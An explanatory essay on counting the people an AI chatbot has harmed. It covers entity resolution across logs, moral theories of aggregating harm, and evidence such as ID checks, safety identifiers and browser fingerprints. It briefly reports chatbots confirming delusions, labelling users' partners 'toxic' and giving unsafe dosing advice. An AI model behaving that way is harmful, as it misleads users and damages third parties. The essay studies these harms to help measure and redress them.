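# Telling whether an AI system's harms fell on one person many times or on many people once

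## What is the question, and who has to answer it?

Companies that run AI chatbots keep records of the conversations. These companies, and researchers who work with them, search the records for cases in which the system harmed someone, for instance by confirming a delusion or by writing something false and damaging about a named person. To turn the resulting list of records into a list of people, they have to decide which records concern the same person, a task that computer scientists call entity resolution, record linkage or deduplication. This is often hard with conversations, and sometimes impossible.

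Suppose a company finds fifty records in which its chatbot told someone with a heart condition that skipping a dose of a prescribed drug would be fine, and the person skipped it and felt worse. If each record concerns one harmed person, the records alone are consistent with any number of victims from one to fifty. One man may have asked fifty times over a spring, fifty people may have asked once each, or twelve people may have asked, one of them thirty times. These cases call for different responses and may differ in moral weight, but a count of "fifty harmful interactions" doesn't distinguish between them.

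### Events, sessions, accounts and people

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up four units. A harm event is one occasion when an AI interaction leaves someone worse off or wrongs them. A session is one continuous conversation between a user and an AI system. An account is a registered login. The fourth unit is the person, and the question is about people.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, makes a similar separation in its work on AI incidents. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* lists the affected entity and the harm event as distinct components of any AI harm. It uses "event" only for harm that has happened, and calls harm that might happen an "issue". The affected entity can be a person, a group or a company. CSET also requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour, so a user does not count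 as harmed by the AI just because they were already in distress when they arrived.

A count in any one of the four units can't be reliably converted into a count in another. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes sessions in which the assistant wrote ready-to-send romantic messages across fifty to a hundred or more exchanges, with the user returning each time for the next line. If a dozen of those messages went badly, one session would contain a dozen harm events. Counting accounts doesn't reliably show how many people were harmed either, since a family may share an account and one person may have two.

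A news report on OpenAI's figures shows how easily counts of users, conversations and messages can be confused. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. These figures measure signs of distress in users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. The English version of *ChatGPT*, a report by the German news site heise online, presented the share of users as a share of conversations and the share of messages as a share of chats. It then took 0.15% of 800 million weekly users and arrived at 1.2 million conversations. That calculation gives 1.2 million users. Each had at least one such conversation, so the number of conversations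 could be much higher, but OpenAI's figures don't show how much. Even the number of users may differ from the number of people, if each login counts as a user.

Persons need a little more care, because it is easy to confuse what makes someone the same person over time with how we find out who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates these two questions, using fingerprints as an example. A court may rightly conclude from matching prints that you are the criminal, but having your prints is not what makes a past person you, since you could lose your fingers and survive, and somebody else could have prints just like yours. An account number is also evidence of who someone is, but it is less reliable than a fingerprint. The man with the heart condition is still one victim if he forgets his password and opens a new account, and two sisters who share a login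 are still two victims.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Some say it is a continuing mind, and others say it is a continuing body. For ordinary chatbot users, both theories give the same count of people, because each user has one mind and one body throughout. The fifty records therefore have a true number of victims, even if no one ever learns it, and the difficulty is almost entirely in finding evidence of that number.

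### The harmed party may not be the user

So far the victim has been the user, but it is often a third party who is affected by the conversation without taking part in it. Sharma and colleagues found that the potentially distorted beliefs in the conversations they studied were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. The assistant told users that a partner was "narcissistic" or "toxic", and some users decided to end relationships based on these judgments. A partner wrongly described this way may have suffered a harm event without ever having an account.

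When an AI system harms people other than its users, the number of accounts doesn't show the number of victims. Fifty pupils, each with their own login, might use a chatbot to write cruel material about one teacher, or one pupil might use it to write such material about fifty classmates. A single piece of text can also wrong several people, so fifty records could involve more than fifty victims, and the upper limit in the opening example no longer holds.

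According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban accounts. The company may also refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. The account in such a case identifies the person who poses the danger, but only the conversation can show who is in danger, and it may not.

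### Who faces the question

Three parties may need to tell one victim from many, and they start from very different material.

The first is the AI model, in the middle of a conversation. It has the text so far, plus whatever the company supplies from elsewhere. It can recognise that a user has skipped three doses since the session began, but it can't detect one skipped last Tuesday without outside information. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges a related safety problem, that a conversation may look benign when the warning signs were in an earlier one. OpenAI's remedy is a "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier safety-relevant context, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses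 improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The work covers only those two areas for now. The notes are meant to help the model judge a request and weren't built for counting victims, but a model would need roughly this kind of note to recognise that the same person has been harmed twice.

The next party is the provider, the company that runs the system and holds the logs. It can in principle link all the sessions under one account, and OpenAI's weekly user figures suggest that providers can count by user when they want to. They may also choose not to. Sharma and colleagues, two of the four at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, but for privacy reasons they examined each conversation separately and did not track users across them. They rated 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1,100, as having severe potential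 to distort the user's view of reality. They calculate that a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Both figures count conversations with a potential for harm, and the study's method cannot show how many people had them. Sharma and colleagues list this inability to follow users across conversations as a consequential limitation, since it often takes later conversations to find out whether a user acted on the advice.

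Outside monitors have the least information. The best-known example is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers and researchers build mostly from press reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes how each incident gets a number that links all the reports about it. This is also entity resolution, but for events. By 2024 the editors had grouped more than 3,000 reports into about 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Counting reports would have overstated the number of incidents about fourfold.

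A single incident in the database can still involve many victims. One entry concerns a US government investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Another covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying in part on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between grouping all the harms of such a scandal as one event and treating the harm to each family as a separate incident. They expect the problem to grow with popular language models, where even a small error rate can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. They also warn that the number of people harmed may be unavailable to the monitor, or impossible for anyone to obtain because the logs are gone or never recorded it. Compulsory reporting would not solve the second problem.

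Some reporting laws require companies to count events rather than people. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. For good privacy reasons, the report may contain no identifiers or personal information about users. The office will publish the data. If an operator reports 10,000 referrals, neither the office nor the public will be able to tell from that figure whether 10,000 people each received one or a few hundred people received dozens.

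### False merges and false splits

Sorting records by person can produce two kinds of error. A false merge treats different people's records as one person's, and a false split treats one person's records as belonging to several people.

In this example, records 1, 2 and 3 concern Ines, and records 4 and 5 concern Viktor. The table gives the true grouping and four mistaken ones. Its last two columns show two measures from *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024), each summed over all five records. A record's overclustering error is the number of records grouped with it that concern someone else, and its underclustering error is the number of records about the same person that were placed in other groups.

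| Grouping | Victims | Harms per victim | Overclustering | Underclustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} {4, 5} (true) | 2 | 3 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 1 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| {1, 2} {3} {4, 5} | 3 | 2, 1 and 2 | 0 | 4 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} {5} | 2 | 4 and 1 | 6 | 2 |
| {1, 2} {3, 4, 5} | 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 |

The second row contains only a false merge, so it has one victim too few and shows one person suffering five harms when nobody did. The third row contains only a false split, so it has one victim too many, and Ines's three harms are divided between two people, two for one and one for the other.

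In the last two rows both errors occur and cancel out in the total, so a company that checked only the total would see the correct number of victims, two, and be satisfied. But in the fourth row Viktor has almost disappeared as a repeat victim (a person who suffers more than one harm event in the period), while four harms appear under Ines's name. The fifth row is worse in a way, because it correctly shows one victim harmed three times and the other twice, but swaps the two people. If the company used that row to help the person it hurt most, it would write to Viktor instead of Ines.

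The records alone are not enough to detect such errors. *Case Count Metric for Comparative Analysis of Entity Resolution Results* (2026) explains that the usual scores for a grouping rely on a truth set, which states for every pair of records whether the two belong together. Five records make ten pairs, and fifty make 1,225. A company that knew the truth about all 1,225 would already know who its victims were. It could estimate the scores from a sample of pairs, but this is laborious, and someone would still have to find out whether the records in each sampled pair belong together.

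### The number of victims and the spread of harm

The question may be about the number of distinct people harmed, or about the distribution of harms among them, which is how many people suffered one harm, how many suffered two, and so on. Adding up the people in the distribution gives the number harmed, but that number isn't enough to work out the distribution.

Suppose we know from a reliable source that the fifty records involve ten victims, an average of five harms each. All ten people may have suffered five harms, or nine may have suffered one each and the tenth forty-one. The first case has ten repeat victims and the second has one, but a company that knows only these totals cannot tell which case it has.

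Knowing the number of victims can usefully narrow the possibilities. If the fifty harms fell on forty victims, then forty of the harms were someone's first and the other ten were repeats, so between one and ten people were harmed more than once. Without a count of victims, that number could be anywhere from zero to twenty-five.

Even for a small set of records, these quantities differ greatly in how many values they can take. With fifty harms, the number of people harmed can take fifty values. The distribution of harms per person can take 204,226, the number of ways to write 50 as a sum of positive whole numbers when order is ignored. The fifty records can be sorted into groups, one per person, in about 1.9 × 10⁴⁷ ways. Compensation or an apology requires this grouping, because only it shows which harms fell on whom. A regulator who wants to know how widely a fault has spread needs only the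 number of people harmed.

Averages from published figures have the same limit. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages indicate potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If all those messages come from those users, each of them sends, on average, a fifth (0.03 ÷ 0.15) as many attachment-related messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. If the average user sends twenty messages a week, for example, that is four attachment-related messages each. The average would be four if everyone in the group sent four, but also if 97 in every 100 sent one and the other three sent 101 each.

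## Why does it matter whether the harms fall on one person?

Under some moral theories, only the total amount of harm matters, so it makes no difference whether one man missed fifty doses or fifty people missed one each. Under most theories, it also matters how much each person lost, though the theories differ on how it matters.

A choice between two repairs shows where the theories disagree. Suppose everybody starts at a well-being level of 100, and the engineers have time to repair only one of the chatbot's two faults. If they leave the dosing fault, it will cause another fifty missed doses next month, each of which lowers the well-being of the person who skips it by one unit. If they leave the visa fault, the chatbot will give one user, Noor, the wrong deadline for an application, which will lower her well-being by 45 units. Nobody can measure well-being this finely, but made-up numbers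 make it clear which facts each theory uses.

### Totals, and priority to the worse off

Simple summation, the method of classical utilitarianism, adds up the losses regardless of who bears them. The dosing fault causes a loss of 50 units whether it harms one person or fifty, and the visa fault causes a loss of 45, so on this view the company should repair the dosing fault. If the company accepted this view and knew the loss from each harm event, it could choose without any entity resolution.

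The priority view, which Derek Parfit named in his lecture *Equality or Priority?*, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Alex Voorhoeve (2015) explains that standard versions give badly off people extra, but not infinite, weight. This weight depends on how badly off a person is in absolute terms, not on inequality as such.

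One simple way to build in this priority is to take the square root of each person's well-being before adding.

- If fifty people each fall from 100 to 99, each loss counts as 10 − √99 ≈ 0.0501, and the total is about 2.51.
- If one person falls from 100 to 50, the loss counts as 10 − √50 ≈ 2.93.
- Noor's fall from 100 to 55 counts as 10 − √55 ≈ 2.58.

So the company should repair the visa fault if the missed doses fall on fifty people, and the dosing fault if they all fall on one. The last unit the one man loses, from 51 to 50, counts for about 0.070, 40% more than his first. It hurts him no more than the first did, but it counts for more because he is worse off by the time he loses it.

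The number of victims isn't always enough to decide whether Noor should come first. If ten people miss five doses each, the loss is about 2.53, and she should. But if nine people miss one dose each and the tenth misses forty-one, the loss rises to about 2.77, which is enough to put the ten ahead of her.

The size of the difference depends on the function chosen. With a natural logarithm instead of a square root, which gives more weight to the badly off, the concentrated loss is 38% greater than the spread one, rather than 17%. People's starting levels can matter even more. If fifty people start at 25 and each lose one unit, their losses together come to 5.05 on the square-root scale, compared with 2.93 for the man who falls from 100 to 50. A company that holds the priority view therefore needs to know who was already badly off, as well as which records belong to the same person.

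### Limited aggregation

The priority view still lets small losses to many people outweigh a large loss to one. If the doses fell on 52 people instead of 50, the loss would total 2.61. Under this view, the company would then have to let Noor lose 45 units so that 52 people could keep one unit each.

Many people balk at such trades when the gap is wide enough. Voorhoeve asks whether a health manager should ever prevent some number of cases of paraplegia instead of saving one young adult's life, and then asks the same about mild day-long headaches. In an online survey he reports, 64% of 532 respondents answered yes for paraplegia and no for headaches. Only 4% answered yes to both, the answer that summation and standard priority views imply. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence about the general public.

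Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, fits the majority's answers. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The manager adds up the relevant claims, weighted by their strength, and satisfies the set with the larger sum.

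Voorhoeve tests whether a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one by imagining that you hold the weaker claim and care about yourself as much as morality permits. You may save yourself from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death. But you may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are irrelevant to death, however many people have them. Mann (2026), whose thesis defends this approach as the Relevance View, places it midway between adding up everyone's claims and never adding them.

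In the company's case, it is hard to believe that someone could rightly insist on keeping one unit while Noor loses 45. If no one could, Noor comes first whether fifty people, 52 or 52 million would each miss a dose. Neither summation nor the priority view implies this. But if one man will miss all fifty doses, his claim of 50 units is stronger than hers, and the company should repair the dosing fault.

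Frances Kamm, whose work Voorhoeve builds on, applies a similar idea to ties. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Rationing irrelevant utilities and inter vs intrapersonal distribution* (2012) recounts a case in which a serum can save either A or B, and giving it to A would also cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks it would be unjust to choose A for that reason instead of holding a lottery, even if doing so would cure a million sore throats, but that saving C's leg could be a reason to choose A.

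Voorhoeve's *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do* reports an argument that each of us has a duty to put up with a very small loss to save another person's life, so such losses to many people can't add up to a reason against the rescue. It therefore matters whether the small losses fall on the same person. You have a duty to put up with one sore throat to save a stranger, but it is much less clear that you have a duty to put up with one every day for the rest of your life. Losses that are irrelevant when spread over many people may be relevant when one person bears them all.

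Kamm is less certain about larger losses. She suggests that many people each losing an arm might sometimes outweigh a life, but elsewhere she denies that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia could. Voorhoeve thinks it would be absurd for a public health service to follow that second view.

Limited aggregation has the awkward consequence that a new claim can reverse the order of priority between existing ones. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as large as the strongest competing claim. A hundred people who would lose one unit each then take precedence over ten who would lose seven each. Now the company discovers a third fault, which will make one person lose fifty units. The hundred small claims are no longer relevant, because one is less than a tenth of fifty, so the ten people now take precedence over the hundred. Critics find this dependence on other claims implausible, and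 Voorhoeve defends his principle against them. It also creates a practical risk for a company with imperfect records. If the company wrongly merges several people's records, it can appear that one person has lost fifty units, and that false claim can exclude real people's smaller claims.

Companies can make the opposite mistake by deciding case by case. Suppose a man will miss fifty doses and lose one unit each time. If the company weighs each dose separately against someone who would lose 45 units, it will decide against him every time, and by the end of the month he will have lost fifty units, more than the other person stood to lose. Each loss leaves him worse off and so strengthens his later claims, but only slightly. The company can see that his claim is for fifty units only if it considers the whole month.

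### Comparing people one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) treats an act as wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Only an individual's own reasons count as grounds for rejecting a principle, so a group has no complaint beyond those of its members. Noor's complaint about losing 45 units is stronger than anyone's complaint about losing one, but weaker than that of a man who will lose 50. On this view, the company needs to know the largest loss any single person faces.

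Equal complaints cause trouble for Scanlon. If a rescuer can save either one person or five from death, each of the six has an equally strong complaint about being left to die. Scanlon wants the rescuer to save the five, and argues that if the additional people made no difference, they could object that their lives had counted for nothing. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, finds that Scanlon's solution fails, but argues that reasoning from individuals, properly done, leads to adding claims together in some conflicts and not in others. Muñoz, in *Each Counts for One*, points out that Scanlon's argument tacitly assumes that one more person on one side must break a tie, which someone who doubts that numbers count can deny.

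John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, doubts that harms to different people add up to something worse. He imagines that he owns a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin to give all six an even chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty strangers. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than his own, David can ask, "Worse for whom?" Death would be worse for David and for each of the five, but none of them would lose more than one life.

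Taurek says the same of pain: "Suffering is not additive in this way." Many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. He suspects that people who think the numbers matter react to fifty people in pain as if one person had a pain fifty times as intense. A false merge introduces a similar confusion into the data by recording several people's harms as one person's.

Taurek's method depends on whether fifty harms fell on one person, because it compares what each person stands to lose. If fifty people will each lose one unit, none of them stands to lose anything like Noor's 45, but a man who will lose all fifty units does. His losses come at different times, so they never amount to a single moment of intense suffering, any more than fifty people's headaches amount to a migraine. But they are all losses to him, and Taurek says he cares about the loss to a particular person.

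Taurek had argued that a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, and that a bystander may therefore save the man's arm too. Parfit replied the following year in *Innumerate ethics* (1978). He identifies the premise that the man and the bystander must have the same duties, and asks whether some difference between them could make it false. An obvious candidate is that the man would lose an arm by saving the stranger, while the bystander would lose nothing. The company is like the bystander because it will lose neither the doses nor the visa.

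Taurek makes an exception that may apply to the company. A coastguard captain whose ship belongs to everyone on an island may have a duty to sail to the larger group, because the islanders could all have agreed to that rule before anyone knew where they would be. Users who pay for a chatbot might agree to a similar rule about repairs. But Taurek adds that people who know they live at the sparsely populated end of the island have less reason to agree, and a user with an unusual heart condition is in a similar position.

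### Norcross's defence of adding up

In *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross (1997) argues that anyone who judges acts purely by their outcomes must accept that enough small harms outweigh a large one. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but it isn't worse than billions of them. Similarly, enough sprains are worse than a broken ankle, and the comparisons continue up to some severe mutilation, enough cases of which are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), some finite number of headaches is worse than a death.

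Avoiding this conclusion means giving up transitivity or rejecting a step. Rejecting the last step means saying that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds incredible. A defender of limited aggregation can also avoid the conclusion, because Voorhoeve's principle is about whom to help, while Norcross's argument is about which outcome is worse. Under that principle, each harm can be relevant to the next more serious one even though headaches are irrelevant to death, but this leads to the reversal in the example of the three faults.

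Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, objects that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. The series of harms must also reach death in a finite number of steps, which isn't guaranteed just because every harm short of death has a slightly worse one above it. If each harm closes half the remaining distance to death, the harms keep getting worse but never reach it. Norcross can answer that his own series does reach death, through mutilation, but his argument then depends entirely on that last step.

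Norcross also argues that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, and not having one mainly makes life more convenient for many people. Yet few people think the government is obliged to impose it. Norcross considers eight possible differences between not imposing the limit and killing someone to cure headaches, and rejects them all. Carlson calls the analogy dubious.

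One of the eight proposed differences is that nobody can say which road deaths a lower speed limit would have prevented. Norcross replies with the example of a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. It makes no moral difference whether he has their names written down first or drops a hydrogen bomb that makes it impossible to find out who they were. Likewise, an AI company that can't identify its victims has harmed them just as much. Another proposed difference is that the victims of fast traffic also benefit from it. Norcross points out that some are pedestrians who don't, and third parties harmed by a chatbot often don't benefit from it either.

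Norcross's second defence, in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), uses risk. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five on average. But people accept risks of that size to avoid a day-long headache, so it also seems better for five million people to run the risk than for all of them to have the headache. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. The weak point is that people who accept the risk do so to avoid their own headache. It is less clear that the same reasoning allows a company to relieve five million people's headaches if doing so kills someone else.

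### The separateness of persons

This objection to trading across lives is called the separateness of persons. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism takes a rule of choice suited to one person and applies it to a whole society. A person can sensibly sit through a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a worse week later, because the same person gets the benefit. When one person is harmed and others benefit, their benefit doesn't compensate the person harmed. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no larger social being whose gains could make up for an individual's sacrifice.

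If they are right, matching records to the right people matters for benefits as well as harms. Suppose a chatbot harms Viktor and helps Ines, and the company files both conversations under one name. Its records then show one user whose harm was offset by an equal benefit, when Viktor was harmed and got nothing in return.

Philosophers disagree about which theories the separateness of persons objection undermines. Brink (1993) argues that a utilitarianism that gives priority to the worse off is compatible with the separateness of persons. Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, complains that people often raise the objection but rarely explain it. Chappell (2025), in *Separate people have independent value*, argues that a view fully respects people's separateness only if it counts the torture of five people as five times as bad as the torture of one. Muñoz concludes that the debate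 is at a stalemate after fifty years, and that a commitment to treating people as equals doesn't settle it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit replied that being the same person over time consists only of bodily and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. Many of these weaken over the years. If he is right, the boundary between two people is less deep than it seems, and the one between a child and the old man he becomes is deeper. Parfit thought this could affect principles of fair distribution in two ways. They might apply within a single life as well, so that it could be unfair to burden a child for the sake of the adult he will become. They might also have less weight everywhere, which would strengthen the case for simply adding up benefits and burdens.

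Even someone who accepts Parfit's argument has little reason to treat the fifty missed doses in the chatbot records differently. The man who skips a dose at the end of the month remembers skipping one at the start, and he has the same heart condition and the same worries. The argument would be stronger if the harms stretched over fifty years.

Small harms are also hard to weigh against large ones within a single life, which suggests that separateness can't be the whole explanation. Norcross (1997) discusses a series of very long lives, devised by Stuart Rachels and developed by Larry Temkin. The first contains two years of torture, and each later life contains pain that is slightly milder but lasts twice as long. Each life seems worse than the one before, but the last, with a mild hangnail for some 32 million years, seems better than the first. Norcross distrusts the intuition that the last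 life is better, because nobody can imagine living that long. If such a lifespan were scaled down to eighty years, the two years of torture would last about 2.6 minutes. If he is wrong, and trivial pains never add up to a terrible one even within one life, then fifty trivial harms may not give a repeat victim a serious claim.

### When one harm changes the next

Norcross stipulates that the person with the hangnail neither goes mad from it nor stops noticing it. Real harms may get worse with repetition. A heart patient may get through one missed dose easily but end up in hospital after the tenth. Someone whose chatbot has confirmed a delusion fifty times may be much harder to talk out of it than someone who heard it confirmed once. But people adapt to some harms, and others, such as losing a job, can't happen to the same person again the next week.

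These are questions of fact, and the answers can change the verdict even if we simply add up the harms. If each missed dose harms the same man 2% more than the one before, fifty of them do him about 84.6 units of harm instead of 50. If each harms him 2% less, the total is about 31.8. That is less than Noor's 45, so adding up the harms then favours repairing the visa fault. It would still favour repairing the dosing fault if fifty people had each missed one dose.

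Adaptation can also reverse the priority view's ranking, so that harm spread over many people counts as worse than harm concentrated on one. On the square-root scale, a loss of 31.8 units to one man counts as 1.74, less than the 2.51 for fifty people who lose one unit each. The two cases would count equally if the man lost about 43.8 units. So a company can't assume that the concentrated case is worse. To find out, it would have to follow the same people from one harm to the next, which requires already knowing which records belong to the same person.

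### Which errors change the verdict

The table below again assumes that each harm is a loss of one unit, with no compounding or adaptation. Each arrow points from the repair a view supports on the true facts to the repair it supports after the error. The last column repeats both errors with sixty missed doses instead of fifty. The priority view then supports repairing the dosing fault even if the harms are spread out (3.01 against Noor's 2.58), so neither error changes which repair it supports. The entries for limited aggregation assume that a loss of one unit is irrelevant to a loss of 45. The entries for Taurek assume that he would spare Noor if the others each faced a loss of one unit, that he would toss a coin between her and one person facing a loss of fifty or sixty, and that no earlier agreement with users binds the company. The table doesn't cover what the company should do when it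 can't tell which case it is in.

| View | False merge: fifty people taken for one | False split: one person taken for fifty | The same errors with sixty doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple summation | No change | No change | No change |
| Priority view (square root) | Visa → dosing | Dosing → visa | No change |
| Limited aggregation | Visa → dosing | Dosing → visa | Both changes remain |
| Scanlon's comparison of complaints | Visa → dosing | Dosing → visa | Both changes remain |
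| Taurek's comparison of losses | Visa → coin toss | Coin toss → visa | Both changes remain |

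## What do accounts, devices and memory reveal about who was harmed?

To avoid false merges and false splits, a company needs evidence about who was behind each conversation. From strongest to weakest, it may have identity documents, payment details, logins, user codes that other businesses pass on, device and network data, and a chatbot's stored notes about a user. This order is rough because evidence that prevents one error may not prevent the other. A passport check makes it hard for one woman to pass as two people, but it can't show whether her sister typed the next message. All six kinds of evidence are about users, so they rarely help identify a harmed third party.

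### Identity documents

Anthropic introduced identity checks for some Claude users in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine safety and compliance measures. They must then show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Anthropic hasn't said what share of users will be asked.

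Persona, an outside verification company, holds the images. Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep its own copies. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the records, but its help page doesn't give the period. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. It is unclear whether looking for repeat victims would count as a safety obligation, so Anthropic might be able to tell that two accounts belong to one person but not be free to use that fact.

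Age checks give companies much less information. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use the service. An adult misjudged as under 18 can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an identity verification company, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. If 800 million users had dates of birth spread evenly over sixty years, about 36,500 of them would share each date. Anthropic receives even less information, learning only whether the user passed (*Age assurance on Claude*).

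Even perfect verification doesn't show who uses an account later. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age, so age prediction can't detect a twelve-year-old boy who later borrows his mother's verified account. Verification also can't reveal that one person has two accounts unless someone compares the two sets of documents, or at least a lasting record derived from them.

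### Payments and logins

A payment card can connect accounts that have different names and email addresses. Stripe, a large payment processor, gives merchants a "fingerprint" for each card number, so a merchant can see, without storing the number, that two customers paid with the same card. The evidence usually lasts as long as the company's billing records, which it often keeps after the subscription ends.

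A payment card shows only who paid for an account. A father may pay for three children's accounts, and an employer for two hundred employees' accounts, so treating everyone on the same card as one person would produce false merges. When a bank replaces a lost card, the new number can produce a false split. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, so this evidence doesn't exist for them.

A login is weaker evidence of identity, but far more people have one. The company running the service can see every conversation under a login, usually until the user deletes the conversation or the account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that businesses building on its models generally make users register and log in. It suggests that linking to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account may help, and that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces risk further. These measures make extra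 accounts harder to open, but people can still have two email addresses, sometimes for good reasons such as keeping work separate from private life.

OpenAI has let people use ChatGPT without logging in since April 2024. If a man asks about his heart medicine without an account on Monday and again on Friday, he may leave two records with no shared login.

### Codes that other businesses pass on

Many people use GPT or Claude through another company's product, such as a health app. The app's owner knows which user sent a request, but the model provider may know only which app it came from, so an app's ten thousand patients can look to the provider like a single customer.

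Providers let businesses attach a code for each user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* calls this code a safety identifier and recommends making it by hashing the user's email address or internal user number. A hash function turns text into a random-looking string and always gives the same string for the same text, so OpenAI can recognise the user again without receiving the address. The code is a pseudonym, a stable label that stands for a person without naming them.

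Even a small difference in the input changes the code. If the app hashes "Ines@example.com" one day and "ines@example.com" the next, OpenAI receives two unrelated codes for one woman. The same thing happens if she changes her email address. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI allows businesses to send a session number instead, so a returning visitor looks new in each session.

The code is also optional, and the business has to supply it again for each session and each of OpenAI's interfaces. If the health app sends a code with text requests but omits it from voice calls, a patient harmed once by text and once by voice will be hard to recognise as the same person.

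The opposite mistake, treating several people as one, can hurt people. After a high-confidence policy violation, OpenAI may block a code from its models, and it currently cannot unblock individual codes. If thirty pupils share a classroom login and one triggers a block, the other twenty-nine lose access too. The pupil responsible may be able to return with a new account, so OpenAI asks businesses to prevent blocked users from opening one.

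Similarly, Anthropic's *Create a Message* lets developers attach an opaque user code, which the company may use to detect abuse but which must not contain names, email addresses or phone numbers. A newer feature, described in Anthropic's *User Profiles*, lets a business register its customers with details such as a country and a hashed email address. Anthropic doesn't verify these details. A profile may represent a person or a whole company to which the business resells Claude, so counting profiles would mix people with firms. Businesses could also add their own code for each customer in an older field, but Anthropic doesn't require that code to be unique, so two profiles can carry the same one.

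Some apps reach several providers through a gateway, a service that relays requests. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a setting that sends OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta a pseudonymous code for the end user behind each request. If the gateway passes the same code unchanged to two providers, they could compare records and discover that both had harmed the same person, which they couldn't do if each received a different code.

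### Devices and networks

A company that runs its own website or app can also record each visitor's network address and device details. When a request comes through another business, the model provider may see only that business's server.

Everyone on a home or office connection usually shares one network address, and mobile operators share addresses much more widely. *A Multi-perspective Analysis of Carrier-Grade NAT Deployment* (Richter et al., 2016) found such sharing in more than 90% of the mobile networks it examined. Yet addresses can last long enough to be useful. *Don't Count Me Out* (Mishra et al., 2020) followed 2,230 people for 111 days and found that 87% kept at least one address for more than a month. When a home or office connection's address reappears, it is good evidence that someone from the same household or workplace has returned, but it doesn't reliably show which person.

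Websites can also recognise a browser by its fingerprint, the combination of settings such as its version, fonts and screen size, without storing anything on the device. *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (Eckersley, 2010) found that 83.6% of about 470,000 browsers had a unique fingerprint, but its sample came from visitors to a site about browser tracking, who were unlikely to be typical. *Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) reported that only 33.6% of about two million fingerprints from a popular French website were unique, and only 18.5% of those from phones. Many people use the same phone model with the same factory settings, so a company that relied on fingerprints alone would often count different people as one.

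The combinations also change whenever a browser updates. *FP-STALKER* (Vastel et al., 2018) describes software that links old and new versions of a fingerprint. It could follow a browser for about 54 days on average, and 26% of browsers for more than 100 days. A company using it to look for people harmed repeatedly over a year would lose track of most of them partway through. A person who uses both a phone and a laptop also has two fingerprints from the start.

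### Stored memory and what the model receives

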